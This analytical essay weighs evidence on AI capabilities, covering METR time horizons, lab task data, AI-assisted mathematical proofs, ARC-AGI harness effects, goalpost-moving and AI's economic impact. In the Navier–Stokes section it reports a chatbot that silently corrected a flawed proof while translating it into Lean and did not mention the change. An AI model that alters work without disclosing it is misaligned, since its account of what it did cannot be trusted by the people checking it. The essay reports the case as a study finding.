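| 50% | 4 hours 49 minutes |
| 80% | 27 minutes |
| 90% | 7 minutes |
| 95% | 2 minutes |
| 99% | 7 seconds |

The last three rows are extrapolations, and the final one is almost certainly too pessimistic, because a few badly written tasks would be enough to keep even a perfect model from scoring 99%. But the table shows why "AI can do five-hour tasks" and "AI can't be trusted with a ten-minute task" can both describe the same model.

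The choice of success rate can reverse a ranking. OpenAI's GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, released the same month, had a 50% time horizon of about 2 hours 42 minutes, well below Claude's, but an 80% time horizon of 32 minutes, slightly above Claude's. Claude's result therefore looks like a large advance over GPT-5.1-Codex-Max only at the 50% success rate.

Which success rate is appropriate depends on how easily people can check the work. If wrong answers are easy to spot, a model that succeeds half the time is very useful, because five independent attempts have a 97% chance of including a right one. If nobody checks and a task requires ten correct steps, a model that gets each step right 80% of the time gets the whole task right only 11% of the time. Mathematics is an extreme case of easy checking. A system that finds a valid proof once in 10,000 attempts can still solve the problem if a computer can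 reject the other 9,999.

### Witkin's case against METR's tasks

Unlike most work, METR's tasks have clear goals and automatic scoring. Lee adds that real tasks often connect to other tasks, that their goals can change along the way, and that people may disagree afterwards about whether the work was done well.

To measure how much this matters, METR rated its tasks on 16 "messiness" factors, such as whether the surroundings change while the model is working and whether it must use a limited resource efficiently. Witkin points out that no model in the original study succeeded on more than 30% of the messier half. He thinks this should have been the headline result, since those tasks are closest to real work.

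*Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (2025) gives a partial answer. Models did worse on messier tasks, but they improved at a similar pace on the messier and less messy halves, so messiness seemed to lower performance without slowing progress. The 30% figure is also dated, because the best model in the study was Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which had a time horizon of about an hour.

METR later published evidence supporting Witkin. In August 2025 it reported that Claude 3.7 Sonnet had passed the automatic tests on 38% of 18 tasks from real open-source software projects. But when METR's staff read a sample of the code that had passed, none of it was good enough to use unchanged, and it often lacked documentation or proper tests.

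Witkin also objects that models may have memorised some of the answers. METR acknowledged that about 34% of the tasks in its main collection had public solutions. Witkin traced 35 of the 46 groups of tasks that METR took from that collection. Eleven of those groups had public solutions, and the tasks in another ten were public. Memorisation could have raised scores by an unknown amount, and could have steepened the trend if newer models had memorised more. But when METR enlarged its task set in January 2026, the estimated pace of progress rose, which is hard to explain by memorisation unless the answers to the new tasks had leaked as well.

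Witkin's strongest criticism is of the times recorded for humans. METR hired 140 engineers, mainly through its staff's professional contacts, and the study used 286 successful attempts at 97 tasks, or about three per task. Witkin argues that nobody can generalise from so few people in one social network. He also objects that METR paid them by the hour, which rewarded them for working slowly.

The objection about pay looks weaker once the bonuses are included. By Witkin's own description, an engineer who succeeded received a bonus of half the hourly rate times the average time for the task, and the fastest received a further bonus of the full rate times the average. If the average is ten hours and the rate is $100 an hour, an engineer who finishes fastest, in eight hours, earns $800 + $500 + $1,000 = $2,300. One who takes 12 hours earns $1,200 + $500 = $1,700. An engineer with no hope of being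 fastest had a reason to work slowly, but the scheme as a whole didn't favour slowness.

The small sample is a more serious problem, though it affects some conclusions more than others. If all the human times were double their true values, every time horizon would be doubled too, and a 12-hour horizon would really be six hours. The doubling time would not change, and models would reach any given level one doubling later. Witkin is therefore right to distrust the hours on the chart, but wrong that we can learn almost nothing from it. The hours are least reliable at the top of the chart. METR's Joel Becker told Lee that adding or removing one task could have moved the estimate for Claude Opus 4.6 from about 14 and a half hours to eight or 20.

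### Tasks from inside OpenAI and Google

Looking at real work is a better way to find out whether AI can do it. In November 2026 Naam did this in *The Real World vs the Graphs*, using records from two AI companies. OpenAI had published its agents' monthly success rates on internal research tasks of different lengths, and Google had published a similar chart for a single period when it released Gemini Argon. Naam read off the task length at which the agents succeeded 80% of the time, which was nine minutes at Google and 16 at OpenAI. He contrasts these figures with the much longer time horizons projected from capability scores. The OpenAI figure includes an upward adjustment he made to allow for faulty tools and for tasks that were ambiguous or impossible.

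Naam's ratios of 33 and 41 imply projected horizons of about 8.8 hours for OpenAI (33 × 16 minutes) and 6.2 hours for Google. The original *AI 2027* scenario was off by even more, a factor of over 100. He adds that the gap is widening, because OpenAI's 80% horizon grew much more slowly than the projections did between June and October.

Part of the gap comes from using projections. In the chart Naam reproduces, the longest 80% horizon METR had measured was four hours, for Claude Mythos Preview, which is 15 times OpenAI's 16 minutes. METR found in its original study that its contractors took 5 to 18 times as long as the regular maintainers to change METR's own software. OpenAI's researchers know their own code, so a ratio of 15 could come almost entirely from experts working faster than contractors. However, Mythos Preview was months old by October, and a newer model should have a longer horizon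 on METR's tasks, so the true ratio is probably higher than 15.

Researchers also choose which tasks to give AI agents. As agents get better, they probably give the agents harder tasks of the same length, which would hold down the success rate even while the agents improved. Naam's adjustment for ambiguous tasks doesn't correct for this.

The evidence that the gap exists is clearer than the evidence that it is widening. On OpenAI's tasks of four to eight hours, the agents' success rate rose from 13% in March to 35% in October, so their odds of success rose by a factor of 3.6. If success declines with task length as gradually as it did for Claude Opus 4.5, the agents could do tasks about nine times as long in October at the same success rate. If it declines twice as steeply, they could do tasks three times as long, which still means that task length doubled every four to five months. Naam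 could be right about June to October if most of the gain came in the spring, or if the agents improved on long tasks but kept failing short ones for reasons that have little to do with the model.

The disagreement matters for forecasts. A 33-fold gap is about five doublings, or 20 months if each doubling takes four months. If performance on real work improves as fast as test scores, Naam has found a delay of less than two years. If it improves more slowly, the delay will keep growing, and forecasts based on test scores will get worse each year.

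### What the proofs of 2026 establish

The most impressive AI results of 2026 are in mathematics, and some are among the best checked. They bear on several older claims about what language models could never do. In *The False Promise of ChatGPT* (2023), the linguists Noam Chomsky and Ian Roberts and the AI researcher Jeffrey Watumull argued that such systems can describe and predict but not explain. In 2025 Thomas Wolf, a co-founder of the AI company Hugging Face, compared models to excellent students, who answer other people's questions but don't ask the new ones that lead to great discoveries. Many people also said that a system trained on existing text would never discover anything.

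High scores on FrontierMath are only moderate evidence against these claims. Even in Tier 4, its hardest section, the people who wrote the problems already know the answers, and a program checks the final answer without judging the reasoning. A proof of an open problem is much better evidence of discovery, because nobody had solved it before.

On 20 November 2026, Alpöge announced that he and Claude had proved the Riemann hypothesis, a claim from 1859 about a function that governs how prime numbers are distributed. He released about 17 million lines of code in Lean, a language in which a computer can check every step of a proof. The next day, the organisations behind Lean and its main library, Mathlib, endorsed a joint statement. According to Mint's *Two separate maths groups confirm Anthropic’s Levent Alpöge solved the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026), the statement certified that the code states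 the hypothesis correctly and that the proof is valid.

The code might have proved something easier than the Riemann hypothesis, so the checkers used two independent tools to compare its statement with the one already in Mathlib. The checking software might also have had a bug. Hindustan Times' *Why mathematicians must rely on machines to check new results* explains that programmers have written versions of Lean's core in several languages, and that a bug in one is unlikely to be in another. Several of these versions accepted the proof. According to unwire.hk's *黎曼猜想證明獲 Lean 社群正式認證 Claude 協助破解 167 年數學難題* (2026), Andrew Sutherland of MIT published his own checks, which showed that all 175,187 files compiled and that the main theorems relied only on Lean's three standard axioms. The proof also covers a generalised version of the hypothesis for one family of functions, but not for every function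 to which mathematicians have extended it.

Doubting the Riemann hypothesis just because AI helped prove it would now be unreasonable. The Clay Mathematics Institute hasn't decided whether to award its $1 million prize for a solution, partly because the rules were written before AI. International Business Times' *Claude-Assisted Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) reports that no human yet fully understands the proof.

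Alpöge's share of the work is harder to establish. By his own account, he steered the project towards a promising approach, and Claude then made advances beyond his command of the mathematics. The mathematician Steven Strogatz, quoted in Off the Kuff's *Has the Riemann Hypothesis been solved?*, thought Alpöge had played a central role in choosing which ideas to explore, and compared him to "a very skillful jockey riding a really fast horse". Hoel's demand for a control applies to people too. If someone with much less training had given Claude the same problem and got nowhere, we would know that Alpöge's contribution was essential.

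A human may also have been close. On the same day, the Stanford mathematician Ravi Vakil announced a 900-page draft proof that Alessandro Masullo had worked on for almost 12 years without AI. Masullo's former supervisor considers it credible and sees no major gaps, but mathematicians are still checking it. Brian Conrey, a specialist on the hypothesis, had told AFP that he didn't think "any human was about to find this" (*Anthropic researcher claims Claude helped solve 167-year-old maths mystery*). If Masullo's proof holds up, Conrey was wrong, and the AI-assisted result is weaker evidence that AI can do what people can't, though still strong evidence that AI can contribute to discoveries at the highest level.

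OpenAI's proof about the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe how fluids move, involved less human guidance during the work. It shows that a fluid starting at rest can reach unlimited speed in a finite time under a smooth external force. OpenAI says in *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* (2026) that about 10,000 agents found the proof 88 hours after it launched the first ones. Staff chose the problem, assigned different versions of it to different groups, moved agents from other problems, gave them the solution to a related problem that other agents had just solved, and used another AI tool to pass useful ideas between groups. None of this required staff to supply the mathematical argument.

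However, the agents started from a strategy that people had invented. Quanta Magazine's *AI Has Solved One of Math’s $1 Million Millennium Prize Problems* (2026) traces it to Diego Córdoba and Luis Martínez-Zoroa, who combined an infinite series of well-behaved solutions into one that breaks down. Their version needed a force that wasn't smooth, and the missing step was to make the force smooth. The result is still as much of a discovery, since most human mathematicians also build on other people's strategies, but it is weak evidence that AI can come up with a new approach to a field.

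Lean has checked the Navier–Stokes theorem, but that doesn't settle whether OpenAI's written proof is right. In *Navier-Stokes lost in translation*, Bastounis, Circelli and Hansen (2026) show why with a small example. They gave a chatbot a flawed proof that x³ − x² − x + 1 is never negative when x is at least −1. It factorised the expression as (x − 1)(x + 1)² instead of (x − 1)²(x + 1). When they asked the chatbot to translate the proof into Lean, it produced a correct proof without mentioning the change, and Lean accepted it.

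Bastounis and his co-authors found similar mismatches in OpenAI's work. One estimate in the written paper needs four extra derivatives of a function, while the closest Lean version needs five and so proves something weaker. They argue that the Lean check is no evidence that the written proof is right, though they don't claim the proof is wrong, so mathematicians still have to read it.

NPR's *AI solved one of math's hardest problems. Humanity learned nothing (so far)* (2026) quotes James Maynard of Oxford, who says it has been very hard to extract any human understanding from the 166-page paper. The claim that language models can't discover anything is no longer defensible, at least in mathematics. The claim that they can't explain has held up better, but a paper this hard to understand shows only that this system didn't explain this proof well. Chomsky and his co-authors were also thinking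 mainly of explanations of how the world works, which a proof in pure mathematics doesn't test.

Wolf's doubt that AI can ask new questions has also held up fairly well, since people chose the problem in each of these cases. The closest thing to an exception came in August, when people at Anthropic asked Claude to work on the Riemann hypothesis. Claude failed, but it proved something new about a related question, a result Anthropic calls an "unintended byproduct" of the request.

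Some doubters now describe these results as mere search, because thousands of agents tried ideas until a computer accepted one. Denying mathematical ability on these grounds is the redescription fallacy, since human mathematicians also try many ideas and discard most of them. But the objection is a good reason not to expect the same success elsewhere. Few jobs have a tool like Lean that can reject bad attempts with almost no effort, and a system that depends on such a tool may be of little help with tasks like planning a wedding.

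Eliezer Yudkowsky drew a much larger conclusion, writing that people had named the Riemann hypothesis in advance as the obvious "coal mine canary" for dangerously advanced AI. Naming a test in advance is better than choosing one afterwards, but someone also has to explain why passing it requires the dangerous ability. In Nick Bostrom's 2014 example, an AI turns the solar system into a computer to prove the hypothesis. This illustrates the danger of giving a very powerful system a narrow goal, but it doesn't show that finding the proof requires such a powerful system.

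People who think a goal is far away find the distance just as hard to judge as people who think it is close. In August, Scientific American wrote in *No, Anthropic's AI didn't just solve math's hardest problem* that the Riemann hypothesis was "no closer to being solved than it was a week ago". That was a sensible reading of Claude's result, which didn't address the hypothesis itself. In October, OpenAI announced a proof of a weaker statement, the quasi-Riemann hypothesis, which the Oxford mathematician Jonathan Keating had never expected to see in his lifetime. In Hindustan Times' *AI may have solved the most important problem in mathematics*, he still called the full proof a "very big leap forward" from there, but that leap took six weeks.

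## When changing the standard is fair

When an AI system does something that doubters said it couldn't, the doubters often reply that the task didn't need intelligence after all. Proponents call this moving the goalposts, which means replacing a standard with a harder one after someone has met it. The charge is sometimes right, but a result can also show that the old standard was bad, and then people ought to change it.

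### The AI effect

The AI effect is the tendency to stop counting a task as a sign of intelligence once a machine can do it. The historian Pamela McCorduck called it an "odd paradox" in her book *Machines Who Think*. Recognising speech and reading printed text were once central problems in AI. When programs could do them reliably, people came to see those programs as ordinary software. That left the field with the problems it hadn't solved, so anyone who judged AI by what was still called AI would have seen mostly failures.

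People usually sum up the effect as "AI is whatever hasn't been done yet" and credit the remark to the computer scientist Larry Tesler. Tesler corrects the quotation in *CV*, writing that around 1970 he said "Intelligence is whatever machines haven't done yet". He was describing people who define humanity partly by its supposedly unique intelligence, and who therefore have to deny that anything a machine or an animal can do is intelligence.

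The misquotation is about which programs people call AI, and that label makes no difference to a forecast. Tesler's own version is about intelligence itself. If intelligence means whatever machines can't do, machines will never be intelligent, however capable they become. No result from next year's models could count against this belief, but it also gives no reason to expect those models to disappoint.

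### Hofstadter on chess

In *Gödel, Escher, Bach* (1979), the cognitive scientist Douglas Hofstadter wrote that a program might one day beat anyone at chess, but only if it had general intelligence. Such a program, he added, might say that it was bored with chess and would rather talk about poetry. He had reason to think so, because the best programs of the mid-1970s played only as well as good amateurs. His friend Eliot Hearst, a psychologist and chess champion, had also argued that programs would never match the best players without a general ability to recognise patterns and abstract concepts.

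IBM's Deep Blue proved him wrong. It won a game against the world champion, Garry Kasparov, in February 1996 but lost the match, then won a rematch in 1997. Davis's *Retrospective Review of Godel, Escher, Bach*, written between the two matches, called the prediction "thoroughly disproved". Deep Blue could only produce extremely good moves. It couldn't say what checkmate was, or whether a bishop on a black square could ever reach a white one.

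Hofstadter said in 1996, "My God, I used to think chess required thought. Now, I realize it doesn't." He compared Deep Blue to a machine that flies without flapping its wings. His inference was right, even though it looks like the AI effect. He had believed that only a general intelligence could beat everyone at chess. Deep Blue could beat almost everyone and plainly had no general intelligence, so he could no longer treat good chess as evidence of it.

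Kasparov drew the opposite conclusion from the same game. In Time's *THE DAY THAT I SENSED A NEW KIND OF INTELLIGENCE*, he wrote that he got his "first glimpse of artificial intelligence" when Deep Blue offered a pawn, which he thought was a very human move. But he was judging by the move alone. Davis's questions about bishops and checkmate were a much better way to find out whether anything like human understanding lay behind the move.

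Davis was less convincing when he argued that Hofstadter was still right in a deeper sense. He said Kasparov had won the match by stepping back from the game and working out where Deep Blue was weak, which no program could do. He added that his point would stand even if a later program won. So he counted Kasparov's victory as evidence for his view but refused in advance to count a defeat against it.

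Others dropped chess as a standard once a computer had beaten the world champion. According to the Computer History Museum's *Endgame*, a panel of experts in 1984 couldn't agree on whether a computer would ever beat the best human player. In 1998, a year after Kasparov's defeat, the logician Selmer Bringsjord argued in "Chess Is Too Easy" that computers would never be the intellectual equals of people. The Wilson Quarterly's *Blues for Deep Blue*, which summarises the article, says he accepted that computers might one day beat grandmasters regularly.

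After Deep Blue, Hofstadter fell back on music and literature, a standard he had held long before. In 1979 he wrote that a program would need emotions as complex as ours to compose beautiful music. Later, at the Eastman School of Music, he had a pianist play two mazurkas and asked the audience which was by Chopin and which was by a program called EMI. Many of the teachers took EMI's piece for the Chopin. Hofstadter was shocked, and told Google engineers in 2014 that EMI had terrified him. In a 2023 interview, excerpted in *Douglas Hofstadter changes his mind on deep learning and AI*, he listed chess, Go, translation and poetry as things computers "shouldn't be able to do" and said that some of his most basic beliefs were collapsing.

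One success by a program that does only one thing is easier to dismiss than many successes by a single system. Deep Blue could only play chess, so people had evidence, apart from how well it played, that it wasn't generally intelligent. A language model that translates, writes poems and explains checkmate may still lack something important, but people would need evidence other than narrowness to show it.

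### How to tell revision from evasion

Four questions help to separate a fair change of standard from an excuse:

- Did the doubter offer the old standard as proof of intelligence, or only as something hard?
- Did they choose the new standard before they knew the result?
- Does the new standard predict anything new?
- Do humans meet it?

Someone who predicts only that AI won't win a mathematics medal is wrong if it does, but they haven't committed to calling the winner intelligent. Hofstadter had made that commitment about chess. Someone who offers a standard as proof of intelligence has to either accept that a program that meets it is intelligent or give up the theory behind the standard. Giving up the theory is reasonable, but they should then trust their next standard less. Suppose a doubter is 90% sure that each of three tasks requires general intelligence, and narrow programs then do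 all three. If that confidence was justified, the chance of being wrong about all three was 0.1% if the judgments were independent, and still only 10% if they had to be all right or all wrong. The doubter was probably overconfident about what the tasks required.

The question about prediction comes from *Summits and Goalposts*, an essay that compares the dispute with two episodes in astronomy. Astronomers who believed that everything circles the Earth explained the planets' movements by adding smaller circles, called epicycles, to the main ones. In the essay's account, these additions fitted past observations but didn't lead to any new discoveries. When Uranus strayed from the path Newton's theory predicted, astronomers added an unseen planet to explain the difference. But they also calculated where it had to be, and Johann Galle pointed a telescope there and found Neptune.

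The essay takes the distinction from the philosopher Imre Lakatos. He called a research programme progressive if its changes lead to new predictions and insights, and degenerating if they only explain away failures. A new prediction can also be false. Astronomers later explained an oddity in Mercury's orbit by another unseen planet, Vulcan, which doesn't exist. Their reasoning was fair because they had said where to look, which also allowed the mistake to be found.

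A doubter who says that AI "still doesn't really understand" after it meets their earlier standard should likewise name something that a system without understanding will fail to do. If the AI then fails at it, the new standard deserves some trust, even if the doubter thought of it late. People often notice their assumptions only when a machine comes close to meeting the standard they had stated. *Summits and Goalposts* gives the example of a student who knew some friends only through online messages. When AI companions arrived, she realised she had always assumed that such friends would meet if one of them happened to be nearby.

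Asking whether humans meet the standard guards against impossible demands. If general intelligence requires matching the best specialist in every field, no person has it either. A standard that people can't meet may still make sense for practical purposes, such as controlling an aircraft, but failing it doesn't show that AI lacks an ability people have.

### The ARC-AGI tests

The standard in the ARC-AGI series of tests has changed twice. In 2019 the AI researcher François Chollet defined intelligence as how efficiently a system acquires new skills, and published a set of puzzles to measure it. Each puzzle shows a few pairs of small coloured grids, and the solver has to work out the rule that turns the first grid in each pair into the second, then apply it to a new grid. ARC Prize's *Leaderboard* describes the first two versions as tests of "passive fluid intelligence" and the third as a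 test of adapting to new interactive environments.

| Version | What it tests | Results |
|---|---|---|
| ARC-AGI-1 (2019) | Finding a new rule from a few examples | About 5% in 2019, about 80% in late 2024 (OpenAI's o3) |
| ARC-AGI-2 (early 2025) | Interpreting symbols, combining and applying rules | Close to human level after about a year |
| ARC-AGI-3 (March 2026) | Exploring an unfamiliar game, finding its goal and planning | 0.43% in spring 2026 (GPT-5.5), then 62.7% or 99.9% in September (GPT-6 Astra) |

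*Summits and Goalposts* describes this as a progressive programme, because each version specifies in advance what people can do and current models can't. This is mostly right, since people do well on all three versions and the prediction held for the third, where models close to human level on ARC-AGI-2 scored under 1%.

A later result also supports replacing ARC-AGI-1. Cognizant's *Small AI Model Reaches 76% on ARC-AGI 1* (2026) reports that a small model, trained for a little over four hours and only on puzzles of this kind, solved about 76% of the public ARC-AGI-1 tasks but only 17% of ARC-AGI-2. Cognizant was testing its own model, and ARC-AGI-2 is harder anyway. Still, like Deep Blue, the model is good at one kind of task and useless for anything else, so a high score on ARC-AGI-1 can't prove general intelligence.

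The ARC-AGI series can't show that AI will always lack something. Low scores on the first three versions didn't last, and the maintainers replace each version as models catch up. The next version, ARC-AGI-4, is already on the way, and Case and Danger's *Understanding is Compression, Problem-Solving is Search, Intuition is Pattern-Matching* describes its subject as "open-ended innovation". Announcing the subject in advance is fair, but a doubter who cites each new low score as proof that AI isn't intelligent also has to say what a high score would prove.

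### GPT-6 Astra's two scores

GPT-6 Astra has two scores on ARC-AGI-3 because the same model was tested with two different harnesses, the software that connects a model to the test. With the standard harness, the model carries forward only the notes it selects. The other, the Provider Adapter, preserves the model's hidden reasoning between moves and condenses long conversations so that the model can reuse earlier work. ARC Prize reports in *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* that Astra scored 62.7% with the standard harness, at a cost of $26,000, and 99.9% with the adapter, at a cost of $19,000.

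The harness mattered more than how long the model reasoned. TNW's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* reports that Astra scored 96.7% with the adapter and reasoning effort set to none, 34 points more than with the standard harness at full effort. TNW also admits that it compared Astra's 99.9% with 7.8% for OpenAI's earlier GPT-5.6 Sol, although Sol's score came from the standard harness.

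With the same harness for both models, Astra's score of 62.7% is about eight times Sol's 7.8%. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) says that preserving Sol's reasoning and condensing its conversations tripled its score. If that tripling applied to the 7.8%, Sol would score about 23%, and Astra's 99.9% would be about four times as high. Either way, Astra is a large advance, but a much smaller one than the 13-fold gain in the comparison that circulated.

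The right score to use depends on the question. The standard harness is better for comparing models because it gives every company's model the same help. The adapter is closer to what a customer can get from the product. It also seems to allow a fair comparison with people, who don't forget their reasoning between moves. OpenAI made its case for these settings five weeks before Astra's scores appeared, so it didn't invent the argument to defend those scores, though it had started looking into the settings because Sol's scores were so low.

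Other companies may be able to do the same. Strands Agents' *Our production SDK hit 99.95% on ARC-AGI-3* claims that the company's software raised the score of Anthropic's Claude Opus 5 from an official 30.16% to 99.95%. Strands Agents is promoting its own product, and no independent group appears to have confirmed the result. If it is correct, much of the shortfall that ARC-AGI-3 measured in the spring came from the software around the models. A doubter could fairly say that the model alone still falls short, but someone who wants to know what AI can do at work should judge the whole system.

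These scores may already be out of date, since *AI #197* describes GPT-6.2 Astra as the latest frontier model.

### Changing definitions of general AI

Proponents change their standards too. *Summits and Goalposts* quotes the AI policy researcher Helen Toner, who thinks "AGI" was a more useful word when AGI was further away. Around 2006 it distinguished a possible future system from programs that could only filter spam or detect card fraud. Today's best systems meet some people's definitions of AGI but fall well short of others', so two people can agree about everything a model can do and still disagree about whether AGI has arrived.

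A proponent can change the standard unfairly by lowering it. Suppose someone forecast AGI by 2026, meaning a machine that could do any office job. If they now say the forecast came true because a model passes difficult exams, they have lowered the standard. Grading a forecast by the definition its author gave at the time prevents this.

Raising the standard can be fair. *In Defense of “Artificial Intelligence”*, an excerpt from a book that takes rapid progress seriously, drops "AGI" because people have "abused" the term "past the point of usefulness". It substitutes the "Obsoleting Machine", which could join a team indefinitely, do a job from start to finish and make ordinary employment unnecessary. This standard is harder than many definitions of AGI, but people meet it every day, and the excerpt proposes it before any machine has met it. However, the excerpt gives no date, and says that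 whether such a machine is possible matters far more than whether it takes a few years or a few decades. The claim therefore can't fail by missing a deadline, as earlier proponents' predictions have.

Changing a predicted date can also be fair. Expected dates for AGI have moved both later and earlier since 2024, as we would expect if people were responding to evidence. If the date always stayed five years away, with a new excuse each time, proponents would be making ad hoc changes to protect their prediction from the evidence.

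Doubters also offer new definitions. In *The Acemoglu-Gans Exchange on AI* (Gans, 2026), the economist Daron Acemoglu grants that current models have "impressive capabilities" but says that intelligence is "general-purpose and holistic" and usually well adapted to its environment. He suspects that AI companies are creating "distorted intelligence" instead. The distinction could be useful if it led to a prediction, such as that models will keep causing certain kinds of security failure however high they score. Without one, doubters could still call a system distorted after almost any success.

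### From "it can't" to "it doesn't change much"

Many doubters now accept that AI is very capable but say it has less effect than people expected. That can be an evasion, but it can also be a view they held all along.

The best-known version is the thesis that AI is a "normal technology", which the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor proposed in the spring of 2025. They compare AI with earlier general-purpose technologies such as electricity. Researchers have to improve the methods, companies have to turn them into useful products, and then people have to adopt the products and reorganise their work. Better models speed up the first step, but the later ones depend on habits, institutions and laws, so they expect the full effects to take decades. In *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology*, Narayanan and Kapoor (2025) add that "normal" doesn't mean mundane or predictable.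 They also warn that readers who came round to the thesis because GPT-5 was disappointing may have misunderstood it, since it doesn't depend on models staying weak.

Narayanan and Kapoor had therefore taken their position before the mathematical proofs and the ARC-AGI-3 scores of 2026, so those results are no reason to accuse them of moving the goalposts. Their earlier project, *AI Snake Oil*, dealt with AI's present and near-term effects, and a sceptical view of today's products is compatible with either view of the future. The charge is fairer against someone who used to say that AI wouldn't affect jobs because it couldn't do the work, and who now says that it can do the work but still won't affect jobs. That person needs a new argument. There may be a good one, but they should be less confident until they find it.

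In November 2026 Hanania conceded that AI had improved rapidly and asked how much longer we have to wait for the economic effects. People proposed judging AI by such effects before it could pass exams. OpenAI's charter has defined AGI since 2018 in terms of doing most economically valuable work better than people, so proponents have little reason to object when doubters apply an economic standard.

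### Adoption, output and jobs

So far the economic evidence mostly supports Hanania. In *Where Is the AI Jobs Apocalypse?*, McCrory (2026) reports that one in five American companies uses AI in at least one part of its business, and two in five in the information sector. McCrory is head of economics at Anthropic, which has an interest in people believing that AI is useful, yet he asks why AI hasn't raised unemployment and says that it doesn't systematically handle all the tasks of any job. By his measure, which adjusts for the technology's rising quality, AI output grew by over 2,000% a year in both 2024 and 2025, or more than 440-fold over the two years, while nothing in the job market changed on a similar scale.

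The expected effect on growth is also modest. *The pause before the gale*, from February 2026, cites a Morgan Stanley estimate that AI investment, including its effect on productivity, would add a little over 0.4 percentage points to American growth in 2026 and 2027. An economy that would have grown by 2% would instead grow by about 2.4%, a difference that is hard to distinguish from ordinary variation in growth. Some of the extra growth would come from building data centres rather than from anything the AI does.

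Lichtenberg (2026) reports in *The AI boom hits its ‘final stages’ as Anthropic goes public* that by November American employers were adding only about 50,000 jobs a month. This figure is poor evidence for either side, because many things besides AI can depress hiring. A proponent might attribute the weak hiring to AI, but if AI were replacing workers on a large scale, companies should be producing at least as much with fewer people, and Lichtenberg reports that the bank JPMorgan expected growth to slow.

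### The reply that effects lag behind ability

Proponents answer that economic effects always lag behind the ability that causes them. The delayed gains from electric motors in factories are a real precedent, and *The pause before the gale* describes a similar path for AI, with productivity rising mainly in the minority of firms willing to reorganise their work.

The reply is reasonable, but Narayanan and Kapoor expect a lag too. The two sides disagree about how long it will be, and one year of data does little to settle that. Suppose AI's economic effects had a 95% chance of still being small in 2026 under the normal-technology thesis, and an 80% chance under the view that the transformation will come around 2030. Small effects would then favour the thesis by 95 to 80, or about 1.2 to 1, which should hardly change anyone's mind. They are strong evidence only against the view that there would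 be mass unemployment by now.

theahura (2026), in *AI is not a normal technology*, argues that the only fundamental disagreement left is whether AI will eventually do everything people can do, but better. If it will, it is almost true by definition that no jobs will remain. As a method, theahura suggests paying people to record themselves doing a task and training the next model on the recordings, and says the burden of proof has shifted to those who think AI will never manage some particular thing. After the results of 2026 that is fair as a reply to "never". But it leaves out the question of when, which is most of what the normal-technology thesis is about. Even a machine that could do every job might not take them all, because customers sometimes prefer a person and the law protects some occupations.

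People who say "the effects will come later" can explain away any failure if they never say how much later, and "it takes decades" has the same weakness in the other direction. Both claims become testable if their supporters say what should happen first. If the delay comes from reorganising work, companies that have rebuilt their work around AI should already be pulling ahead of similar companies that have only bought subscriptions. If they aren't, reorganisation probably isn't causing the delay, and proponents would need another explanation for the missing growth. If they are pulling ahead quickly, competitors will have a strong reason to copy them, and it will be harder to argue that the change must take as long as electrification did.

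## How public commentary argues by gotcha

Public arguments about AI often rely on a gotcha, which is a single failed prediction or wrong AI answer presented as if it settled the dispute. Four kinds are common: quoting an old prediction, posting a wrong answer, citing a test of an outdated model, and attacking the opponent's motives. Most gotchas contain some truth, but it supports a much narrower conclusion than the one people draw.

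### The old quotation

Proponents still quote Gary Marcus's 2022 Nautilus essay, *Deep Learning Is Hitting a Wall*, against him. It came out a year before GPT-4, a large advance on GPT-3. His defence rests on the phrase "pure scaling", which means improving models only by making them larger and training them on more data.

The text partly supports him. He wrote that "we may already be running into scaling limits", and cited research in which larger models had begun to falter on truthfulness, reasoning and common sense. He recommended hybrid systems that combine deep learning with symbol manipulation, which applies explicit rules to symbols, as in algebra. People who quote only the title leave out both the "may" and the recommendation.

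But much of the essay is about deep learning at any scale. Marcus wrote that it works best when rough results are good enough, that it often has trouble with anything new, and that on its own it struggles "even in domains as orderly as arithmetic". A reader in 2022 could fairly have expected neural networks to stay poor at reasoning until researchers combined them with something else. That expectation has held up poorly. The models that reached the Olympiad's gold-medal standard in July 2025 worked in ordinary language, without a program to check their proofs. This counts against the broader claims about deep learning, though it doesn't refute a claim about pure scaling, because the models' developers had trained them to reason.

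Marcus has also told Communications of the ACM that the essay was about why scaling wouldn't lead to AGI. That claim is safer because nobody can refute it until someone builds AGI, whereas a claim about diminishing returns could have been tested within a year or two.

Marcus's essay itself opens by quoting Hinton's 2016 prediction about radiologists. Marcus could fairly check that prediction because Hinton had given a deadline. People are still arguing about Marcus's own claim partly because it had no deadline.

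Proponents can also declare a refutation too early. FAI wrote that two models released on the same day as the S-curve paper by Ge and colleagues had debunked it "in real time". Later models did undermine the paper's main curve, but a new model can't refute a forecast of time horizons until someone has measured its time horizon.

### The failed answer

In 2024, most language models said that "strawberry" has two r's. *A Primer on Large Language Models and their Limitations* (2024) explains that a model receives the word as a number, called a token, rather than as letters. When people asked ChatGPT to list the letters first and then count the r's, it correctly answered three. OpenAI's o1-preview, an early reasoning model, got it right without this help but took about 22 seconds. The mistake therefore showed a real weakness in spelling, but it was much weaker evidence about whether models could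 reason.

By January 2026 the most advanced models answered the original question correctly, according to *Spelling Bee Embeddings for Language Modeling* (2026), but small changes to it could still lead to wrong answers. Google's Gemini answered incorrectly when the question had an extra r in "strawberry" and a distracting parenthesis. The paper also presents screenshots as evidence that companies had trained their models on the strawberry question. If they did, a correct answer to it is poor evidence that a model can spell.

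The screenshots of failures are selected from a few attempts to trip the models up, so they can't be used to estimate an error rate. Suppose a model gets such questions wrong 1% of the time. Someone who tries 100 of them has a 63% chance of seeing at least one mistake, and if 10,000 people each try one, about 100 of them will have a wrong answer to post. A screenshot of a mistake is therefore likely to appear whether the error rate is 1% or 50%. By contrast, if someone chose 100 questions in advance and the model got 20 wrong, the true error rate would probably be between 13% and 29%.

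One failure refutes the claim that a model never makes a certain mistake, which matters if nobody will check its work, but it doesn't show that the next model will fail too. Jessica Taylor made a more careful prediction in 2023, after setting models a puzzle about writing 20 words with certain repetitions. She thought models might solve that exact puzzle by 2025 but would probably still fail at a similar one that people find easy. In *2025 in AI predictions*, she marks this prediction as false and says she underestimated progress, especially from reasoning models.

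### The outdated test

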